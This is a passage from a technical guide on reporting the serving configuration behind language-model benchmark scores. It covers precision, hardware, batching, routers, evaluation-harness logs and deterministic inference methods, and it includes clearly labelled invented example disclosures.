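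The tester should give the repository, its revision and a hash of each file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. A reader can then confirm that they have the right files before rerunning the evaluation. If the tester published no hash, the reader can do a rough check using the file size, since eight billion weights take about 16 GB at 16 bits each and a little over 4 GB at 4 bits.

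### Self-hosted models: precision and chips

The tester should list precision separately for at least the weights, the activations and the key-value cache, which stores the engine's work on earlier tokens, because "FP8" could describe any of them. Models with linear attention also need an entry for the recurrent state, since changing its precision moved one competition mathematics score by more than 16 points. For 4-bit weights, the tester should also name the quantization method, because two 4-bit formats can affect the same model differently.

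If the tester leaves out precision, readers will probably assume the model ran in the format its developer released. Readers can sometimes tell from the hardware that this is wrong. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB in BF16, at two bytes per parameter, while a standard H100 has 80 GB of memory. A tester who reports running such a model on a single H100 has almost certainly left out a quantization step.

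The chip entry should give the exact product and how many chips were used. NVIDIA sells the H100 as a module with 132 streaming multiprocessors (groups of cores) and as a plug-in card with 114, and it guarantees bit-identical results only when that number is the same. A reader trying to reproduce outputs bit for bit from a report that says only "H100" could rent the wrong version and not discover the mistake until the outputs failed to match.

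The tester should state the degree of tensor and pipeline parallelism and the number of copies of the model, because the number of chips doesn't show how the tester used them. Eight GPUs can hold one copy split eight ways, or eight complete copies that divide the questions among them. Only splitting a copy changes how its sums are grouped. Epoch AI describes the effect of such choices as measurable but small. Readers should be suspicious if the tester doesn't explain why a small model ran on many more chips than it needs.

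### Self-hosted models: batching, caching and kernels

The batch size can't exceed the engine's limit on requests per batch or the maximum number of requests the testing software keeps open at once, whichever is smaller. An engine with a limit of 256 never processes more than 32 requests together if the software keeps only 32 open. "Batch size 32" could refer to either limit, so a reader who copies it into the wrong setting may run much larger batches than the original tester did.

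Memory sets a ceiling too, which readers can use to check a claim about batching. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B stores two sets of numbers (keys and values) in each of 32 layers, with 8 groups of 128 numbers per set. In a 16-bit format that comes to

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token.

An answer of 32,768 tokens therefore needs about 4.3 GB of cache. An 80 GB GPU has about 64 GB left after loading the weights in BF16, enough for roughly 15 answers of that length at a time, or 30 with an 8-bit cache. More requests fit while the answers are short.

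Even a tester who knows all these limits can describe batching under live load only as a range, because the batch size can change from one token to the next. If the software keeps 32 requests open during a long test, the batch stays near 32 for most of the run and then shrinks towards one as the last long answers finish. The engine also processes new prompts while it generates answers to others, so two batches of 32 may involve different amounts of arithmetic. A log of every batch would be very long, and another tester would struggle to reproduce its timing. A useful entry gives the engine's limit, the number of open requests, and the smallest and largest batch, with a typical value if the engine recorded one.

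On a shared service, the tester doesn't know even the range of batch sizes, because other customers' requests never appear in the tester's logs (*The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored*, blog post, 2026). The tester can report only how many of their own requests were open at once.

Batch-invariant kernels make the range unimportant, but readers shouldn't assume that a tester used them, because they can slow inference. In the Thinking Machines experiment, they raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds, according to the same post. The tester should state whether they were used.

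The report needs to state whether prefix caching was on or off. It was on by default in the versions of vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama that Pape and colleagues tested, so a tester who never thought about it was probably using it. It also helps to state whether the cache was empty at the start, because a second run may reuse work from the first. If the first run differs from several later runs that all agree, this reuse may be the reason.

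In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The standard method should leave the large model's token probabilities unchanged, but checking several tokens together can change how the engine groups its sums. Some faster variants accept drafted tokens that the large model would not have produced. The tester should name the method and the draft model, because readers usually can't identify either from the answers.

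The attention kernel, the routine that relates each token to earlier ones, is easy to overlook because engines often choose it automatically. The choice can depend on the chip and the installed packages, so two people who type the same command may run different kernels. The tester should copy the kernel's name from the engine's log, or write "not recorded" if the log doesn't include it.

### Self-hosted models: defaults and software environment

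The report should list the defaults the tester overrode and the values they set, ideally with the full command that started the engine. Without this list, a reader can't tell whether the tester noticed a setting such as Ollama's repetition penalty. But listing a setting doesn't prove that it worked, as when Ollama added a start token that no one had requested.

Published outputs and token counts let readers look for such problems. If the engine counted one more prompt token than the model's tokenizer produces for the same text, it may have added a start token. If its answers are much shorter than another engine's, a repetition penalty is one possible cause.

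A container image packages the engine with the libraries it needs, which saves the tester from listing dozens of versions. The tester should identify the image by its digest, a hash of its contents, because a label such as "latest" can later point to a different image. The GPU driver needs its own entry because it is installed on the host machine, not in the image. A dependency file is a reasonable substitute for an image if it pins versions. If it lists "vllm" without a version, the installer uses whatever version is current.

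*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), a study of when to pass questions from a small model to a large one, reports its setup well but incompletely. A table in its appendix lists exact versions of five Python libraries, including PyTorch 2.10.0 and Transformers 4.57.6, along with CUDA 12.8 and NVIDIA Tesla T4 GPUs on the Kaggle platform. The researchers also recorded each model's repository revision and the commit of their own code. A reader could rebuild most of the software from these details, but the table omits precision, batch size and the number of GPUs. Precision matters here because the T4 has no hardware support for BF16, the format in which developers release many models.

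### Managed APIs

For a managed API, the disclosure has to identify the service and when it was tested, so the tester should give the provider, the full model identifier (including any date or revision), and the test's start and end dates. A short name may later point to a newer model, and a reader who uses it would then test a different model without getting an error message. The dates let readers compare the test with announced changes and outages. Pape and colleagues recommend repeating important evaluations and treating results as time-dependent, since hidden components may change at any point.

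Some providers offer the same model through several interfaces, and the choice can change scores substantially. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, from using its newer Responses interface. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, which simulates customer service. A tester who writes only "via the API" doesn't tell readers which interface was used.

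The report should list the region and service tier where the provider offers a choice. The tier should be taken from the API response, because OpenAI's *Chat*, a reference page for its Chat Completions interface, notes that the tier used may differ from the one requested.

A *system fingerprint* is a code that a provider returns to identify its current server configuration. Testers can record it with every answer and look for changes during the test. It doesn't reveal the engine or chip, and a matching fingerprint doesn't mean the batches were the same. OpenAI still lists the fingerprint as a field for Chat Completions but marks it as optional and deprecated. Glama's *System Fingerprint*, an unofficial guide to xAI's interface, states that every response includes one. Testers can inspect a few responses instead of relying on a third-party page, and should write "not returned" if the field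 is missing.

The tester should also report how many requests failed, how many answers hit a length limit, and how the scoring treated both. When Epoch AI compared hosts of open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, it found rate-limit errors, timeouts, and empty or cut-off answers. Some hosts stopped answers at a lower token limit than they advertised. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and counted any remaining API error as a wrong answer, whereas on its public benchmark site it normally clears all errors before it reports a score. If 10 of the 198 questions ended in errors, the choice between these policies could change a score by up to five points.

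The remaining settings are the engine, chips, precision, parallelism, batching and kernels. If the provider keeps one of these private, the tester should write "not disclosed by provider", because a blank could also mean that the tester forgot to ask. If the provider publishes a setting but the tester failed to save it, the tester should write "not recorded".

### Routers

Behind a router, one model name can refer to several copies run by different companies. *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* (Higton, Tucker and Barrie, 2026) measured the consequences for a common task in social science by using OpenRouter, a popular router, to classify sentences from British manifestos by ideology. The experiment covered eight models and 33 providers, and the models labelled each sentence 100 times. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences received the same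 label every time.

Unanimity over 100 attempts is a strict standard, because a sentence that gets its usual label 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting it 100 times in a row (0.99 to the power of 100). The unanimity figures therefore don't mean that most labels would change from one run to the next. For five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within providers, so naming the provider leaves much of the variation unexplained. On the researchers' own hardware, the same task was perfectly reproducible at temperature zero. Higton and colleagues recommend reporting the fullest available metadata and the raw responses.

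Provider records have already helped to overturn a published result. The paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that DeepSeek's R1 model often wrote gibberish while reasoning about GPQA questions. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), reran the experiment with the same code but another provider. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No answer scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the paper. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8%, so the gibberish was probably not a sign of better reasoning.

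The original configuration allowed two providers, Targon and Nebius, but the saved logs showed that every request went to Targon. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and the new provider, Novita, both used FP8, so reporting precision alone would not have revealed the problem. By the time of the rerun, neither original provider still offered R1 on OpenRouter. The paper's author found the rerun convincing and wrote that he should have tested different providers to see which one served the model properly.

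A description of the routing policy should start with how the router chooses a provider. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the default is a weighted random choice based on price, speed, reliability and other measurements of recent traffic. The weights can change within minutes, so the two halves of a test may go to different mixes of providers. If a tester runs a baseline on Monday and a new method on Tuesday, a change of provider could look like an effect of the method.

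Several settings narrow the choice less than their names suggest:

- A list of preferred providers doesn't exclude the others. OpenRouter falls back to them when the preferred ones are unavailable, unless the tester turns fallbacks off.
- A provider's name may cover several versions of a model. The name "deepinfra" matches both an FP8 version and a "turbo" version of Gemma 4 31B, so the tester should give the full endpoint name.
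- A filter for "fp4" accepts more than one 4-bit format. The possible labels also include "unknown".
- Providers may ignore parameters that they don't support. A tester can exclude such providers with the setting `require_parameters`, which is off by default.

Settings on the tester's account can also restrict or reorder providers. These settings don't appear in the request, so someone who runs the published code from another account may get different routing. The tester should copy the settings into the report.

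The tester needs a record of what happened to each request. OpenRouter's *Get request & usage metadata for a generation* describes a record with the provider's name, the time, the reason the answer ended and every attempted provider, including fallbacks. The record has no field for the engine, chips or precision. Evaluation software can save such records automatically. In the paper, the tester need only include one line per provider, with the number of requests, the number of errors and the score on the questions it answered. Those scores aren't a fair comparison if the providers answered different questions, but a very low score would still be a reason to investigate.

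Readers can sometimes spot a routing fault from the results. Epoch AI found that Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so performance was the same at all three levels. Differences between hosts can also be less obvious. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which one of these models scored differently on the 2025 AIME depending on the host, even with 32 runs per host.

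### Two invented specimens

The model, scores and settings in both specimens below are invented. The first is short enough for the main text of a paper:

> *This example is invented.* Example-32B scored 61.4% on GPQA Diamond, averaged over four attempts at each of the 198 questions. We ran the developer's BF16 weights without quantization on vLLM 0.10.2. We split one copy of the model across two NVIDIA H100 SXM GPUs, and each batch held 1 to 32 requests. We tried no other serving configuration. The appendix lists the file hashes, optimization settings and overridden defaults.

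These three sentences give the settings readers most need to interpret the score, and they make clear that nobody checked how the score would change on another engine. The appendix lists what a second tester would need to rerun the evaluation.

| Field | Invented specimen: appendix entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Example-32B, repository revision 7c1e04d |
| Model files | SHA-256 hash of every file in `hashes.txt` |
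| Chat template | From the same revision, applied by the testing software |
| Engine | vLLM 0.10.2, official release |
| Precision | Weights, activations and key-value cache all in BF16 |
| Chips | Two NVIDIA H100 SXM GPUs with 80 GB each, in one machine |
| Division of the model | Tensor parallelism of 2, no pipeline parallelism, one copy |
| Batching | Engine limit 256, at most 32 open requests, observed batches of 1 to 32 |
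| Prefix caching | On, with an empty cache at the start |
| Speculative decoding | Off |
| Attention kernel | FlashAttention 3 |
| CUDA graphs | On |
| Batch-invariant mode | Off |
| Overridden defaults | Context limit set to 40,960 tokens; full start command in `serve.sh` |
| Check for added tokens | Prompt token counts match the model's tokenizer on all 198 questions |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, at most 32,768 output tokens, seeds 1 to 4 |
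| Container and driver | Full image digest in `environment.txt`; NVIDIA driver 570.133.20 |
| Dates | 3 to 4 March 2026 |
| Failures | Three timeouts, all successful on retry; 11 of 792 answers hit the token limit and counted as wrong |
| Other configurations tried | None |
| Not recorded | Size and contents of each individual batch |

If the same tester had used a managed API, they would put the provider's exact identifier in the model row and "not disclosed by provider" in most of the rows from the engine to the batch-invariant mode. They could still report how many requests they had open. They would add rows for the provider, interface, region, service tier and fingerprint. If they had used a router, they would also add the routing policy and the number of requests per provider.

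### "Evaluated with vLLM on H100s"

A much shorter disclosure might read "evaluated with vLLM on H100s". It rules out Ollama's defaults and tells readers which family of chips to rent, but it leaves these questions open:

- Which release of vLLM ran the test, and with which kernels?
- Which revision of the weights, tokenizer and chat template did the tester use?
- Did the model run in BF16, FP8 or a 4-bit format, and was the cache in the same format?
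- How many H100s were there, of which version, and did they hold one copy of the model or several?
- Did the engine process one request at a time or hundreds?
- Were prefix caching and speculative decoding on?
- Which defaults did the tester change?
- Did any requests fail or run out of tokens, and how did the scoring treat them?

Precision is the most urgent of these settings to report. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the score belongs to the released model or to a quantized version. For Example-32B, the plural "H100s" doesn't show which precision was used. The BF16 weights take 64 GB and would fit on one 80 GB card, though with little room for the cache. Two cards could hold the weights in any of the three formats, so the reader would have to ask the tester.

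## Recording the configuration with evaluation software

Most testers run benchmarks with a *harness*, a program that sends the questions to a model, scores the answers and writes a log, so they don't have to collect every setting by hand. The log usually records the prompts, sampling settings and answers well, but it covers the serving configuration less reliably. A tester who publishes it unchecked may leave out the engine version or list the wrong GPU.

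Evaluators also need to name the harness. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) cites LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on the multiple-choice test MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another.

### What four common tools save

The research group EleutherAI develops lm-evaluation-harness (lm-eval). Its developers want it to run any benchmark on any model reproducibly (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*). It can load a model itself, through transformers, vLLM or SGLang, or send requests to a server that is already running.

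The results file from lm-eval includes the fields `lm_eval_version`, `transformers_version`, `git_hash` and `date`. Another field, `pretty_env_info`, describes the machine, including its PyTorch and CUDA versions, GPU model and driver. The `git_hash` value comes from the folder where the tester runs the command, so it may identify the tester's own project rather than lm-eval.

The `config` block holds `model`, `model_args`, `batch_size` and `device`. The `model_args` entry repeats what the tester typed, for example `pretrained=EleutherAI/pythia-160m,revision=step100000,dtype="float"`. If the tester runs the model through transformers, lm-eval also looks up the loaded model's number format and file revision and saves them as `model_dtype` and `model_sha`. It doesn't do this for vLLM. The vLLM example in EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) sets `dtype=auto`, so a tester who copies it gets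 a log that contains "auto" instead of the format readers need, such as BF16 or FP16.

The batch size can also be "auto". With transformers, lm-eval then looks for the largest batch that fits in the GPU's memory, so the same command may use a bigger batch on a bigger GPU. With vLLM, the engine groups requests into batches itself, and the log doesn't record the groupings. EleutherAI warns that vLLM's output occasionally differs from that of transformers, which it treats as the reference, and provides a script for comparing the two.

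The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) develops Inspect. According to Batzner and colleagues, the `eval` block of an Inspect log holds the model's name, package versions (`packages`), generation settings and task arguments. It also has fields for the Git commit of the tester's code (`revision`), the server's address (`model_base_url`) and any `model_args`. Inspect works with hosted services and local engines, and UK AISI lists vLLM, Ollama and llama-cpp-python among the local options. But `packages` gives the version of Inspect, not of the engine, and precision appears only if the tester passed it as an argument.

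Inspect is more helpful with managed APIs, because it saves the model name that the provider returns with each answer. In an example from Batzner and colleagues, the request was for `gpt-4o-mini`, and the saved answers contained the full name, `gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`.

HELM, from Stanford University, records the configuration in several files. The main one, `run_spec.json`, describes the benchmark, the metrics and the "adapter", which turns each question into a prompt. Stanford NLP's documentation lists adapter fields such as the instructions and the text placed before and after each question. Another field, `model_deployment`, names an entry in HELM's registry of models and services. A reader has to look up that entry in the HELM release used for the run to find out how HELM reached the model. Another file, `scenario_state.json`, stores the time of each request, which a tester can match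 against a server log.

NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator packages lm-eval and other harnesses in containers. *Source code for nemo_evaluator.core.evaluate* shows that the evaluator writes a `results.yml` file with a `git_hash`, the full `command`, the run configuration and the results. The hash comes from an environment variable and is empty if that variable is unset.

The table shows where each tool stores the main settings.

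| Setting | lm-eval | Inspect | HELM | NeMo Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package versions | `lm_eval_version`, `transformers_version`, `pretty_env_info` | `eval.packages` | No field | Header listing component versions |
| Code commit | `git_hash` | `eval.revision` | No field | `git_hash` |
| Model arguments | `config.model_args` | `eval.model_args` | Only the name in `model_deployment` | `command` |
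| Batch size or open requests | `config.batch_size`; `num_concurrent` in `model_args` | `max_connections`, if the tester set it | No field | `parallelism` |
| Device | `config.device` | In `model_args`, if supplied | No field | No field |
| Precision | `config.model_dtype` with transformers; otherwise in `model_args`, if supplied | In `model_args`, if supplied | No field | No field |

### The gap behind an endpoint

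The largest gap appears when the harness sends its questions to an *endpoint*, a network address where a server accepts requests. The server may belong to a commercial provider or be on the tester's own premises. EleutherAI's example of such a test gives lm-eval a model name, an address, the number of simultaneous requests, the number of retries and a batch size. None of these settings identifies the engine, its version, the chips or the precision.

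Many engines accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so the harness can send the same request to vLLM on eight H100s or to llama.cpp on a laptop. The request therefore doesn't identify the engine or hardware. The model name isn't a reliable guide to the configuration either, because whoever runs the server can choose it, and a 4-bit copy may have the same name as the original. The harness also can't detect how the engine batches the requests.

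Some log fields can describe the wrong computer. If a tester runs lm-eval on a workstation and the model on a remote server, `pretty_env_info` lists the workstation's GPU. EleutherAI notes that the `--device` option has no effect for externally hosted models, but lm-evaluation-harness' *Evaluation Config* gives `cuda:0`, the first NVIDIA GPU, as the default device, so a log may list a GPU that the test did not use.

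Readers of NeMo Evaluator results could make a similar mistake with containers. NVIDIA's *lm-evaluation-harness*, which lists the available tasks, gives an image tag and a digest for the lm-eval container. The tag and digest identify the software that sends the questions to the model. The model runs outside that container, since the command for these tasks always connects to an endpoint.

That command also caches the model's answers in the output folder. If a tester changes the server's precision and repeats the test in the same folder, lm-eval may reuse answers from before the change. Using a new folder for each serving configuration prevents this.

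A log that omits the server's settings can show that something went wrong but not why. Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen HELM benchmarks on three models and compared each answer's score with HELM's published records. On one reasoning benchmark, Pythia's published answers were empty and scored zero, whereas the local copy wrote answers and got a few right. Batzner and colleagues attribute the empty answers to how the model was served, but add that records without serving details can't always show the exact cause.

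### Differences that Fang and colleagues could not attribute

Incomplete records cause problems even when researchers run the model themselves. In their study of diffusion language models, Fang and colleagues tried to change one setting at a time. In one comparison, they tested the model LLaDA on MBPP, a set of 500 short programming problems, once with four H100 GPUs and once with four A100s. Twenty-three solutions passed in one run and failed in the other, but the total number of passes differed by only one.

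The saved files show that the harness used a batch size of 1 in one run and 32 in the other, so the batch size may have caused some or all of the switches that appear to come from the GPU type. The same fault affected two comparisons on HumanEval, another programming benchmark. One was meant to vary only the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the output, and the other only the number of refinement steps. Fang and colleagues concluded that they could not attribute the differences in these three comparisons to the intended setting alone.

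Fang and colleagues could spot this problem because the harness had saved the batch size. They had less information about precision. They compared FP16, BF16 and the 8-bit integer format INT8, but not every run's files recorded both the format of the weights and the format in which the software calculated the model's confidence in each token. LLaDA can use this confidence to decide which tokens to keep, so rounding in that calculation could change the text. They therefore do not claim that the confidence calculation always used FP32.

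The plan for the GPU comparisons specified CUDA 12.3 and Python 3.10.18, but not every result file recorded the versions actually used.

For their later experiments, Fang and colleagues recorded both number formats, the launch command, the model and code revisions, the number of processes and the settings of the underlying software. They then launched the newer model LLaDA-1.5 ten times with the same seed on each of two benchmarks and got identical results every time. Because the records were complete, they could say exactly which set-up had produced those results.

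A tester comparing two runs can catch a mismatch like the one on MBPP by checking the logs field by field before looking at the scores. Any field that differs, other than the one under study, could explain a change in score.

### Saving the server's side of the record

When a harness calls a model through an endpoint, a tester who controls the server can supply most of the configuration missing from the harness's log by saving the server's settings with it. The details below are for vLLM unless another engine is named.

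1. Start the server from a script, and save both the script and everything the server prints. The script contains the settings the tester chose, while the startup log also shows those the engine chose. vLLM prints its version, number format, quantization method and degree of tensor parallelism, along with the attention kernel it selected. These lines replace "auto" with an actual format.

2. Ask the server for its version, using the same address as the harness. vLLM returns it at `/version` and Ollama at `/api/version`, and llama.cpp includes its build number in the reply from `/props`. If the answer doesn't match the startup log, the harness is probably connected to a different server. Repeat the request after the last question and check the log for restarts, since a restart alone changed some answers in Blagojevich and Sunderland's experiment.

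3. Save the digest of the server's container image and the output of `nvidia-smi`, a command that lists the GPUs and driver version. A version number may not be enough. Red Hat's *Partner Model Validation Guide* (2025) tells companies to use Red Hat's latest vLLM image, which it lists as release 3.2.2 with vLLM 0.10.1.1 inside. A reader who saw only "3.2.2" could not find a matching vLLM release.

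4. Record how many requests were open, on both sides. When lm-eval uses a text-completion endpoint, it can put several prompts in one request, so `num_concurrent=4` and `batch_size=16` allow up to 64 open prompts. In NeMo Evaluator, the lm-eval tasks can have a default `parallelism` of 10. On the server, vLLM publishes the number of requests it is processing under the name `vllm:num_requests_running`, and a short script can save this number every few seconds. If it rises above the harness's limit, someone else was using the server.

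5. Put all these files in the results folder and calculate a hash of each one. Inspect can store the hashes in its own log through the `--metadata` option. lm-eval has a `metadata` setting too, but lm-evaluation-harness' *entry points* describes it as information for the benchmark task, which the harness passes to the task's download function. A separate text file is safer there. Before publishing, remove any passwords or access keys from the script and logs.

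Testers can also have lm-eval load vLLM directly instead of going through an endpoint. The description of the machine is then correct, and `model_args` includes settings such as tensor parallelism if the tester supplied them. The tester still has to save vLLM's version and startup log. The converter that Batzner and colleagues wrote for lm-eval logs has to infer the engine from the type of model interface, but it lets users enter the engine's name and version.

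With a managed API, the tester has no startup log or container to save.

### Every Eval Ever: a common format

Even complete logs are hard to compare when harnesses use different field names. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, addresses this with Every Eval Ever, a common format for results. Batzner and colleagues describe version 0.2.2 of the format, converters for lm-eval, Inspect and HELM logs, and a public database that held more than 200,000 results from 22,235 models by May 2026.

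The format has fields for the platform and the engine, but none specifically for precision, chips or batch size. For a hosted model, the tester fills in `inference_platform`. For a local one, the tester gives the engine's name and version under `inference_engine`. Both fields are optional. Other settings can go into `additional_details`, which accepts any labels. The main part of a record for the invented Example-32B test might look like this:

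```json
"model_info": {
  "name": "Example-32B",
  "id": "example-lab/Example-32B",
  "inference_engine": {"name": "vLLM", "version": "0.10.2"},
  "additional_details": {
    "weights_precision": "BF16",
    "kv_cache_precision": "BF16",
    "hardware": "2 x NVIDIA H100 SXM 80 GB",
    "max_open_requests": "32",
    "server_log": "server.log"
  }
}
```

Testers choose their own labels inside `additional_details`. A person reading a single record can understand them easily, but a search for all BF16 results would miss some if one contributor wrote `weights_precision` and another wrote `dtype`. The optional `execution_command` field can hold the command used to run the model.

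Most records in the database contain far less. Batzner and colleagues found that the inference platform was missing or marked "unknown" in 98% of rows. About 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for research papers, so this figure largely reflects what papers leave out. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 source formats equal weight, an average of 27% of rows named a platform. Records of local tests may name an engine instead of a platform, and the paper gives no separate figure for engines, so neither figure shows exactly how many results include serving details.

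Automatic conversion can also introduce errors. For Inspect logs, the converter infers the platform from the model's path. If a tester used Inspect's OpenAI connection to reach a private vLLM server, the converted record could list OpenAI as the platform. Testers should check these fields before they submit a record.

A good record can also show that an apparent engine effect has another cause. Batzner and colleagues compared two measurements of Llama 2 7B's perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts a text. A script from the developers of the GPTQ quantization method gave 5.47, while lm-eval running on vLLM gave 8.79. The model's total prediction error was the same in both cases, but the script averaged it over tokens and lm-eval averaged it over words, so vLLM did not cause the difference.

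The format is still changing. EvalEval's *Review summary*, from July 2026, lists 79 open comments on version 0.2.2. One is a proposal for a mandatory field recording whether the model ran locally or behind an API. Another is a question about how to record tests that use a router. The reply is that support for several models in one record will have to wait for a more modular version.

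## Reproducing a score or bounding its error

A reader with a full disclosure can rerun the test and try to get exactly the same output, or estimate how much the score would change under a different serving configuration. A bitwise match confirms that the stated model and settings produce the published answers. An error bound shows whether a conclusion drawn from the score would still hold on a different engine or chip.

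### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM and SGLang have a deterministic mode that provides batch invariance. In this mode, the engine uses one kernel for each operation, and that kernel either never splits a sum or always splits it at the same points.

The engine also has to control how it splits long prompts. In an example from LMSYS, SGLang receives two 6,000-token prompts and processes them in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens. Its deterministic attention kernel works on pieces of 2,048 tokens. The normal scheduler would fill the first chunk with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, which cuts the second prompt's second piece after 144 tokens. A shorter first prompt would move the cut and change how the sums are grouped. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at multiples of 2,048. LMSYS ran several tests on Qwen3-8B, with 50 trials each. Normal mode produced up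 to 18 different outputs in a test, while deterministic mode produced only one in each test.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as a beta. A tester turns it on by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. It works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, on some AMD Instinct GPUs and on Intel GPUs, and the list of validated models runs from very small ones to DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* covered only NVIDIA's H and B series, so a reader with an A100 should check whether the engine version in the report supports that chip.

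In SGLang, the tester adds `--enable-deterministic-inference` to the start command. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the engine chooses an attention kernel to suit the chip unless the tester names one: FlashAttention 3 on an H100, and FlashInfer or Triton on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs. The same command can therefore give different results on two machines, even though each machine's result is repeatable.

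The mode also works with random sampling, because SGLang calculates its random choices from a seed. Every request uses seed 42 by default, so a tester who wants four attempts at each question has to supply four different seeds, or the model will write the same answer four times. However, *Detent* reports that SGLang's seeded outputs still changed in all 20 test cases in which one other request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling. Testers can avoid this by using the same kind of sampling for every request on the server.

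### What the deterministic modes cost

The slowdown depends heavily on the traffic. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran eleven requests at once in SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

| Method | Test | Cost compared with the normal mode | Source |
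|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's mode | Qwen3-8B on one H200, September 2025 | 24% to 55% more time | LMSYS |
| SGLang's mode | GSM8K on four H100s, 8 or 64 open requests | About 1.4 to 1.9 times the time per token | *Detent* |
| SGLang's mode | Chat and long-document traffic on four H100s | 1.6 to 6.3 times the time per token | *Detent* |
| vLLM's mode | Chat and long-document traffic on four H100s | 2.8 to 10.3 times the time per token | *Detent* |
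| Detent's method | Chat and long-document traffic on four H100s | 1.01 to 1.22 times the time per token | *Detent* |

The GSM8K row is the best guide for someone running a benchmark. Some of the highest figures come from servers that received requests faster than they could answer them. A tester can prevent this by limiting the number of open requests.

Detent adds less overhead because it keeps most of the fast kernels. Many of them are already batch-invariant, and the result changes only because the engine switches between them as the batch changes. *Detent* analyses the code that chooses the kernel, finds the few values through which the batch can influence that choice (six for Llama 3.1 70B), and holds them constant. The best constants depend on the traffic, so an operator tunes them before the test. The operator also has to publish them, because different constants can produce different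 text.

None of these guarantees extends to a different machine. Detent's outputs match only on the same type of deployment, with the same model and constants. If the model is split over a different number of GPUs, matching outputs requires special kernels that always add up the partial results in the same order. Older numerical software has similar limits. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that Intel's oneMKL library repeats its results exactly only if the program, the processor instructions and the number of threads stay the same. Fixing the instructions can more than halve the library's speed.

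Most of the evidence that these modes work comes from tests, but *Vosti* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that the answer its single-GPU engine gives to a request doesn't depend on batching, how the engine splits the prompt or cache reuse.

### Higher precision and ReproFuse

Another approach is to make rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token. Running the whole model in FP32 does this but roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, released as a patch for vLLM, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. It stores the weights of the linear layers in BF16, converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them and does all the arithmetic in FP32. Across the GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes they tested, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with LayerCast, compared with over 90% for one reasoning model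 on MATH500 in BF16.

LayerCast makes divergence rare but can't rule it out, because each GPU still adds numbers in its own order. Cooper and colleagues explain how often a difference gets through. A token flips when a change of GPU shifts the gap between the top two logits by more than the gap itself. In their data, the share of tokens with a gap smaller than *x* was about 0.1*x* for small *x*. If the typical shift is *s*, and half of all shifts favour the runner-up, the chance of a flip at each token is about 0.05*s*. The chance that an answer of *L* tokens diverges is then

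1 − (1 − 0.05*s*)^*L*.

The median shift between GPUs was 0.063 in BF16. With LayerCast, it was 0.000018 between an A100 and an L40S. For a 500-token answer, the formula gives a 79% chance of divergence in BF16 and about 0.05% with LayerCast. Extra precision never brings the risk to zero, because in the formula a shift ten times smaller still produces a tenth as many flips. The formula simplifies their calculation, which in the median case predicted 1.5 times the divergence they measured.

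ReproFuse, which Cooper and colleagues released in September 2026, fixes the order of addition as well. It reads the BF16 weights and widens them to FP32 inside the processor's registers, so it never writes an FP32 copy to memory. It avoids tensor cores, whose internal rounding varies between GPU generations, and uses ordinary multiply-and-add instructions with standardised rounding. Matrix size alone determines which kernel runs and how it splits each sum. The GPU adds the partial totals in a fixed order, whichever core finishes first.

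Cooper and colleagues tested the linear layers on an A100, an L40S and an H100, and the three GPUs returned identical bits in all seven test cases. They also ran three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. In ordinary BF16, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of the problems. With LayerCast, the figure was at most 0.51%. With ReproFuse, it was zero in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, Qwen3 4B on GSM8K, the text for one problem diverged because of a near-tie at a single token, but the final answer stayed the same.

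The exception came from the attention kernel, which ReproFuse leaves unchanged. ReproFuse therefore can't yet guarantee identical output across GPU types, although it came very close in these tests. Each run used a single GPU, and nobody has shown that ReproFuse works across different manufacturers' chips. It was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Giving up tensor cores removes much of an H100's advantage, and the cheaper L40S ran ReproFuse faster than the H100 on most layers.

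### Which fields each method needs

A reader who wants to reproduce a score bit for bit has to rebuild one configuration exactly. Bounding the error requires results from at least two configurations and enough detail to understand how they differ.

| Field | To reproduce the bits | To bound the error |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Hash of every file | The same files in both configurations, or a note of any difference |
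| Engine | Exact version or commit, and the deterministic setting | Name, version and overridden defaults for each configuration |
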